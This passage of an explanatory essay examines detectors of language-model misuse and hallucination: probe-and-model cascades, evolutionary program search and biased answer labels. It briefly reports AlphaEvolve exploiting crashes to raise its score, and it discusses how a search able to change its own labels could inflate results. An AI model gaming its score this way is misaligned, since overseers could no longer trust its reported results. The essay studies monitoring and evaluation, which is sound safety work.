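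The best cascade had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. If checking a day's requests with Flash cost $1,000, the cascade would cost about $20 and the probe about 10 cents. The error ranges of the cascade and its parts overlap, but sending more requests to Flash beyond a certain point increased the error, because the probe was sometimes right on clear cases where Flash was wrong. The most accurate system therefore sent few requests to Flash, the most general detector. The paper gives their share as 8 per cent in one place and about 3 per cent in another.

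*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for this from similar work at Anthropic. A probe's scores agreed less with a separate language model's scores than two language models' scores agreed with each other. The probe and the language model could therefore correct some of each other's mistakes, and an equal mix of the two was close to the best.

Their system uses a linear probe to check all traffic for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. During a month of testing on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of it to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this purpose. The system blocked 0.05 per cent of requests and used 3.5 per cent as much computation as the previous generation of safeguards. Professional testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in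 226,000 for a system that ran a language model on all traffic. Those counts are too small to show that this system is safer, but it doesn't seem less safe.

Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the model, and using fewer layers made it worse. INTRA, the detector of false claims, did better on unfamiliar data when its designers restricted it to the middle layers. This may be because INTRA was trained on a single set of short claims, which gave it more opportunity to pick up quirks from the extra layers. Anthropic's probe still needed some human design. Anthropic averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, for much the same reason that the DeepMind team used windows of ten, and wrote a training rule that concentrates on the most suspicious passages. Without these two changes, the probe missed more harmful exchanges. Training on more than about a quarter of the available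 examples brought no improvement.

Google used the DeepMind findings when it added probes to Gemini, although the paper doesn't say whether the searched design was one of them. Other companies have since adopted probes too. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was using them to flag possible cyberattacks as Claude writes its responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes new classifiers that read the model's activations (its hidden states) and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Another system scans only certain conversations. In describing its preparations for a later model, Astra, OpenAI presents classifiers as one layer of protection, alongside training the model to refuse and looking for abuse afterwards.

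### Whether running cost limits Sutton's argument

The most general detector in the DeepMind tests was also the most accurate, as Sutton would predict, but it was too expensive to run on everything. Cheaper computation would not necessarily let companies run a large model on every request, because it also lowers the cost of the model that the detector is checking. Kramár and colleagues point out that monitoring every conversation with a model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. It would still double the cost if chips became a hundred times cheaper. A company that spent the savings on serving a larger model or more users would still have to choose between a cheap detector and a more accurate one.

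The running cost of a good detector matters relative to that of the model it monitors, and it can fall when small models improve. Cunningham's team cut the cost of its language-model classifier to about a third by switching to a newer version and tidying the software around it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that a linear probe did as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the monitored model. Retraining only the monitored model's last layers as a detector beat a separate classifier a quarter of that model's size. In both cases the detector works well because it reuses what a general model has learned, so running cost is a reason to use small detectors but not to write them by hand.

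Sutton's argument therefore seems to hold in a narrower form. A limited budget per request rules out some general methods when the detector is running, but it doesn't limit how much computation a company spends beforehand on training a probe or searching for its structure. The cascade, which spends more computation where it is likely to help, is also a general method that benefits from cheaper chips.

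Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that more computation per request doesn't guarantee a better detector. It is larger than Flash and flagged fewer harmless prompts, but it missed more attacks, so its weighted error was slightly higher. The ranking reversed when the researchers made missed attacks count only a fifth as much, with Pro's error at 0.94 per cent and Flash's at 1.32 per cent. The rolling-window probe then did best of these detectors at 0.88 per cent, and the seed probe, which missed 92 per cent of long attacks, was marginally ahead of the searched one (0.94 against 0.96 per cent). Researchers can adapt a probe to new weights by moving its threshold, but a prompted model that answers only yes or no doesn't have one, and none of the eight other prompts the team tried reduced both kinds of error. Companies do change how they weigh the two errors. Anthropic, for example, set the cybersecurity classifiers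 of Claude Fable 5 to block more harmless requests than those of its earlier models, in order to catch more harmful ones.

A hospital could build the same kind of cascade for uncertainty, using a probe or sequence probability to check every answer and a method that needs more compute to check the doubtful ones. This would probably save less compute than the misuse cascade does. Attacks are rare, so a misuse detector can clear nearly all traffic, but language models often get a large share of difficult questions wrong. If the second check generates ten more answers, using it on 5 per cent of questions adds an average of half an answer per question, while using it on 30 per cent adds three. In the second case, the hospital would gain a good deal from a better first detector.

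## What people still supply: the search space, the labels and the score

In the searches for uncertainty formulas and misuse probes, people decided what the programs could read, provided the labelled examples and wrote the scoring software. Brooks predicted this when he objected that general methods only move human design elsewhere. His objection is stronger if these choices affect the result more than the search does.

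### Evolution against repeated sampling

AlphaEvolve and similar systems have many designed parts that select earlier programs, keep the population varied and switch between language models. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether these parts help by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods.

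The simpler of the two search methods sends one fixed prompt to a language model up to 2,000 times, runs every program that comes back and keeps the best. No program influences any other. The other method, sequential conditioned sampling, starts with 20 programs from the same prompt. For each program in the next round, the software picks three at random from those that ran without errors and adds them to the prompt with their results. After ten rounds it starts over. It never favours higher-scoring programs, so it is not an evolutionary search.

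The researchers compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods, repeated sampling and sequential sampling, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. One problem was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had $20 per problem for model fees. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the expense, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could change the count. But both simple methods also beat it on eight of ten hard optimisation tasks.

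A bigger budget or more expert knowledge may still help. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve, which probably had a far bigger budget and more expert guidance, found an arrangement of 593. The simple methods found 438, and ShinkaEvolve found 402.

These results support Sutton's view more than they support building elaborate search systems, because the elaborate parts are themselves human designs and plain methods did about as well for the same money. The results also suggest a control for Seleznyov's experiment, in which Claude would write 1,000 detectors without seeing any earlier ones. If the best of these matched the best evolved detector, Claude's existing knowledge and the scoring would explain the result, and evolution would have added nothing.

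### Hints and the limits of a search space

ShinkaEvolve's results on circle packing depended heavily on the expert hints in its standard prompt, such as placing circles at the corners and edges of the square. All three runs with these hints reached the best packing ShinkaEvolve had previously found, compared with only one of three without them. The same hints made the simple methods slightly worse, lowering repeated sampling from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to prevent ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. This may be one reason human knowledge helped AlphaEvolve but not the search for uncertainty formulas.

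Changing the search space mattered more than changing the search method. The researchers showed this on the uncertainty inequality, a problem in Fourier analysis unrelated to language models. The aim is to prove as low an upper bound as possible on a certain constant. Mathematicians do this with a weighted sum of standard functions, and the search looks for good weights. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods each lowered it only slightly, to 0.3521.

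Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow eight terms in the sum instead of four, and rescaled the terms so that rounding errors would not spoil the higher ones. With the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods now reached 0.3482. Searching the old space had gained 0.0002, and rewriting it gained another 0.0039, about twenty times as much. Changing the search space can also make results worse. When the researchers limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods got stuck at 2.514.

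The search for uncertainty formulas may have gained nothing from hidden states for the same reason. If the rules had let each program declare weights for software to fit, as Google DeepMind's search did, the search space would have included trained probes. That change would probably have helped more than running the search longer.

### A cheap search with free answers

A well-chosen set-up can make a search quick and cheap. In *EVIL*, Berghaus (2026) used an open-source version of AlphaEvolve to write short programs for three tasks, including predicting the next event in a sequence and filling gaps in a series of measurements. Each search ran for 100 rounds, took between 14 and 37 minutes and cost less than $1 in model fees.

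The programs often matched neural networks. On a set of intensive-care records not used in the search, the event program correctly predicted the type of the next event 87.8 per cent of the time. The best network trained on those records reached 85.5 per cent, though it was better at predicting when the event would happen. The gap-filling program had the lowest error on four of eight datasets with scattered missing values, including two that were new to it. It did worse than a pretrained network at filling long gaps in recordings of human movement. In one test, predicting events took 5 seconds on a single processor core, while a pretrained network needed 16 minutes on a graphics processor. *EVIL Baseline*, an ICML conference abstract on the same work, recommends using such programs to check whether a more complex model is worth having.

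This search had a great advantage over a search for uncertainty detectors because its data contained the answers. Software can score a gap-filling program without human judgment by hiding a known measurement and comparing the program's guess with it. A language model's answer about a drug comes with no such measurement to show whether it is true.

Berghaus also ran one search for 800 rounds instead of 100. It improved on its best validation score 21 times and ended with a program of about 400 lines, but results on the test data did not noticeably improve. He suggests that the search could not distinguish between similar programs because the validation set was too small, the scoring too noisy and the benchmarks too easy. If so, running the search eight times as long did little because the data and the score had become the limit.

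### Choosing the luckiest program

Noisy scoring can also lead a search to choose the wrong program. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on programs that call a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, up to ten times to solve a problem from the AIME mathematics contest. A person can take a minute to write a simple version that gives the model the same problem five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

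ShinkaEvolve, the search system ADAS and plain repeated sampling all searched for a program better than the majority vote, using the 2024 contest. The programs they selected all did worse than the majority vote on the 2025 contest. Their accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent between the two years, compared with about 5 per cent for the majority vote, so the harder questions explain only part of the fall.

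The rest was mostly luck. Each program's score came from 90 answers, three for each of the 30 questions. Suppose a search tries 50 programs that would all get 40 per cent right in the long run. With 90 independent answers each, their scores have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the best of the 50 will score 52 per cent on average. The search keeps that program even though it is no better than the others.

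Testing every program on many more questions would solve this but take a lot of computation. The researchers instead retested only the top fifth, which they estimate takes half as much computation as testing every program thoroughly. With this change and a rule that compares whole sets of test runs instead of averages, repeated sampling found a program about as good as the ten-answer majority vote.

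A hospital with few graded answers would face the same problem. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the measured AUROC of a detector whose true AUROC is 0.75 has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the hospital tried hundreds of programs on those 200 answers, the best program's score would depend a good deal on luck.

### How word overlap mislabels answers

More data reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct labels that are wrong in a consistent direction. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a common source of such labels. Many studies of uncertainty estimation decide whether an answer is right by comparing its words with those of a reference answer, often with a measure called ROUGE-L. Software finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If this sequence has $m$ words, the answer $a$ words and the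 reference $r$ words, the score is

$$F = \frac{2m}{a+r}.$$

The study counts an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3, a threshold that earlier researchers had used.

If the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* appeared and the reference is "1813", a 12-word sentence that includes the right year gets a ROUGE score of 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, any right answer of more than five words fails. A false answer can also pass. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" because one of its two words matches. When the question is what a topographic map shows and the reference is "relief", the answer "elevation" scores 0.

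Such mistakes are common when a model ignores the instruction to be brief. When Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered questions that people had typed into Google, ROUGE counted 7.8 per cent of its answers as right. The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference, and it accepted 39.0 per cent.

People then checked 200 of Mistral's answers, with three annotators for each. Only 40 per cent of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74 per cent of those that GPT-4o mini marked wrong. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary answers.

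### Detectors under better labels

The study scored six published formulas with each set of labels. The table shows the AUROC averaged over three question sets, with no example answers in the prompt. EigenScore, effective rank and LogDet measure how widely hidden states spread. Length-normalised entropy averages log-probabilities over tokens and samples.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, GPT-4o mini labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, GPT-4o mini labels |
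|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Under ROUGE labels, the length of the answer beat all six formulas on both models. Better labels cut its AUROC on Mistral from 0.908 to 0.644. All six formulas also lost accuracy on Mistral, by between 0.05 and 0.17, while on Llama only the three that use hidden states did. For perplexity on Mistral's answers to the Google questions, AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The study reports this as a fall of 45.9 per cent because it divides by the lower score; the usual method, dividing by the original score, gives 31 per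 cent.

Semantic entropy ranked first on both models under the better labels. This is reassuring because Kuhn's team used ROUGE labels when it introduced the formula in 2023, so the AUROC of 0.83 that the team reported on trivia may have been too high.

Length can help detect wrong answers, which tended to be longer in this study, perhaps because a model adds detail to support an early mistake. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found that length came last among the detectors in tests on four models and four datasets, once a language model supplied the labels. The value of length therefore probably depends on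 the model and the prompt. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with a naive classifier built on obvious features of the training data, which would show whether the detector adds anything to length.

### How a search would come to favour length

A small example shows what biased labels would do to a program search. The table has six answers, each to a different question. Four of the answers are right, and ROUGE mislabels three of the six.

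| Answer | Reference | Words | In fact | ROUGE label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | 1 | right | right |
| Mount Everest | Everest | 2 | right | right |
| 23 episodes | 24 episodes | 2 | wrong | right |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | Canberra | 6 | right | wrong |
| The largest planet in the solar system is Saturn | Jupiter | 9 | wrong | wrong |
| Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | 1813 | 12 | right | wrong |

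Suppose a search has produced two programs. One counts words and has a real AUROC of 0.56, little better than guessing. The other gives the six answers uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, in the order of the table. Both false answers score higher than all four true ones, so this program's real AUROC is 1.

The result reverses with ROUGE labels. All three answers that ROUGE labels wrong are longer than the three it labels right, so the word counter scores 1. The excellent detector scores 0.67 because it ranks "23 episodes" as the most uncertain answer, while ROUGE labels that answer right. The search would drop the better program and use the word counter as an example for the next round. Later programs might contain the word count inside a sum of token entropies, where a person reading the code could miss it. AlphaEvolve, at Google DeepMind, similarly exploited crashes because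 they raised its score.

Random mistakes do less damage. Santilli and colleagues prove that label errors unrelated to a detector's scores make its AUROC less accurate but don't favour one detector over another. Errors that depend on something the detector also measures, such as length, do favour some detectors. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for the random case. If each label has a probability $p$ of being wrong, then

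$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p,$$

which holds when right and wrong answers are equally common. With a tenth of the labels wrong, two detectors with true values of 0.80 and 0.70 would score 0.74 and 0.66. The gap shrinks, but the better detector stays ahead if there is enough data.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also measured how far a researcher could improve a method's ranking just by choosing a favourable way to mark the answers. Perplexity was among the three best methods in 12.5 per cent of tests when labels were averaged over several model judges, and in 44 per cent when the labels most favourable to it were chosen for each test. They recommend using several judges and prompts, and found that four judges roughly halved the variation in a method's score.

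### Checking a proof and checking a fact

Mathematics avoids most of these problems because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. In November 2026, Lean checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could referee. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the day after its release, following several independent checks.

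A search for proofs can use Lean's verdict as its score any number of times, and longer or more fluent text doesn't raise that score. People still have to state the theorem correctly, but they do this once and anyone can inspect the statement. Many searches for mathematical constructions have equally exact scores. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes a search for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without containing certain patterns. A short program can count the ones and check for the patterns.

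Software can also mark answers to arithmetic and programming questions, and Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend testing detectors on such questions. The labels are clean, but a detector that works on these subjects may not work on medical advice. In tests by Ou's team, for example, sequence probability ranked one model's trivia answers well but its programming answers no better than chance.

No tool can check open-ended answers the way Lean checks proofs. One pharmacist might accept a chatbot's answer about a dose, and another might reject it because it omits a warning. Even on short factual questions, the annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* had an agreement score of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

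Researchers also have to decide what counts as an error. That study treated a refusal to answer as a hallucination. Llama refused 924 of 4,150 questions in one test, so a detector could improve its score a lot by recognising "I don't know", which is not a false statement. Dubanowska and colleagues argue that a detector is hard to design without a rigorous definition of a hallucination, and suggest looking for narrower, clearly defined kinds of error.

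### An impossibility result

Unlimited computation would not remove the need for labelled errors, at least in the mathematical model analysed in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025). In this model, a possible world is the set of statements that are true in it. The detector has a list of possible worlds, $L_1, L_2, \dots$, but doesn't know which is the real one, $K$. At each step it sees another statement that is true in $K$, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a statement belongs to any given world on the list, and whether the language model would produce it.

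Let $G$ be the set of statements the language model can produce. After each step, the detector outputs a guess about whether $G \subseteq K$, which means that every statement the model can produce is true. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that success is possible for a list of worlds if and only if a program could work out from the true statements which world is real. The computer scientist Dana Angluin established the condition for this in 1980, and very few lists of worlds meet it.

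Suppose all the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the language model produces every one of them. In one possible world every statement is true, and in each of the others exactly one is false. If statement 7 has not appeared after a million examples of true statements, it may be false, or it may just not have come up yet. A detector that classifies the model as free of errors and never revises that answer is wrong in the world where statement 7 is false. If it does revise the answer, statement 7 could then appear, and the same thing could happen with another missing statement, so in the worst case the answer never settles.

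(The paper's own example is less convincing. Each world there consists of the multiples of one number, and the paper takes this to be an impossible case. But a detector can solve it, because the smallest multiple that ever appears is the number itself.)

Labelled errors remove the difficulty. If the detector eventually receives every statement, marked true or false, it will receive statement 7 marked "false". It then checks whether the language model would produce that statement and, if so, reports that the model makes errors. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every countable list of worlds.

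In the model, every statement is plainly true or false, the examples contain no mistakes, and the language model writes without a prompt. The researchers argue that real conditions are harder, which would strengthen the negative result, but these simplifications also weaken the positive one. The positive result allows unlimited time and doesn't show how many labelled errors are enough, and its detector can recognise only errors that someone has already labelled.

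The detector's task also differs from uncertainty estimation. The detector has to reach a final verdict on whether the model ever makes a false statement, while semantic entropy only has to rank answers better than chance, which it can do without labels. So the theorem doesn't rule out useful formulas, but it adds to Rogers's case against reading Sutton's essay as a claim about computation alone, because no amount of computation makes up for the missing labels in the theorem's setting.

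### Models as graders and designers

A supporter of Sutton could reply that people supply the labels and search spaces only until models can. This has partly happened for labels. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), Llama-3-70B graded other models' answers by comparing them with reference answers. The researchers checked 100 of its grades by hand and disagreed with fewer than 6 per cent. Random mistakes at that rate would lower an AUROC of 0.80 only to about 0.76 if right and wrong answers were equally common.

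But the grader had reference answers. Grading is harder without them, and Obeso's team had to let Claude search the web to check the names and dates in long answers. Grading mistakes may also be systematic. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same language model grades the answers and helps estimate the uncertainty, its errors can make the detector look better than it is. A hospital that uses a model as a grader should use a different model for the detector and check a sample of the grades by hand.

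Language models might also redesign the search space. Gideoni and colleagues note that the systems they studied keep it fixed, and see changing that as a promising direction. A language model could plausibly have proposed the researchers' own changes to the Fourier problem, since adding terms and rescaling them are standard techniques. Other researchers are giving people more control instead. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that lets a person inspect the programs in a search, suggest an idea, merge two programs or ban one. Someone who noticed that a search was drifting towards detectors that rely on answer length could step in.

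A search that could change its own labels would need a check that it couldn't change. On Mistral's answers, switching from GPT-4o mini's labels to ROUGE would raise the best AUROC in the table from 0.71 to 0.91 without improving any detector. Rewriting the Fourier problem didn't carry this risk, because the inequality stayed the same and lowering the bound still counted as an improvement. For detectors, people could keep a set of carefully graded answers that the search couldn't change, and accept new labels or a new search space only if the resulting detector did better on that set.
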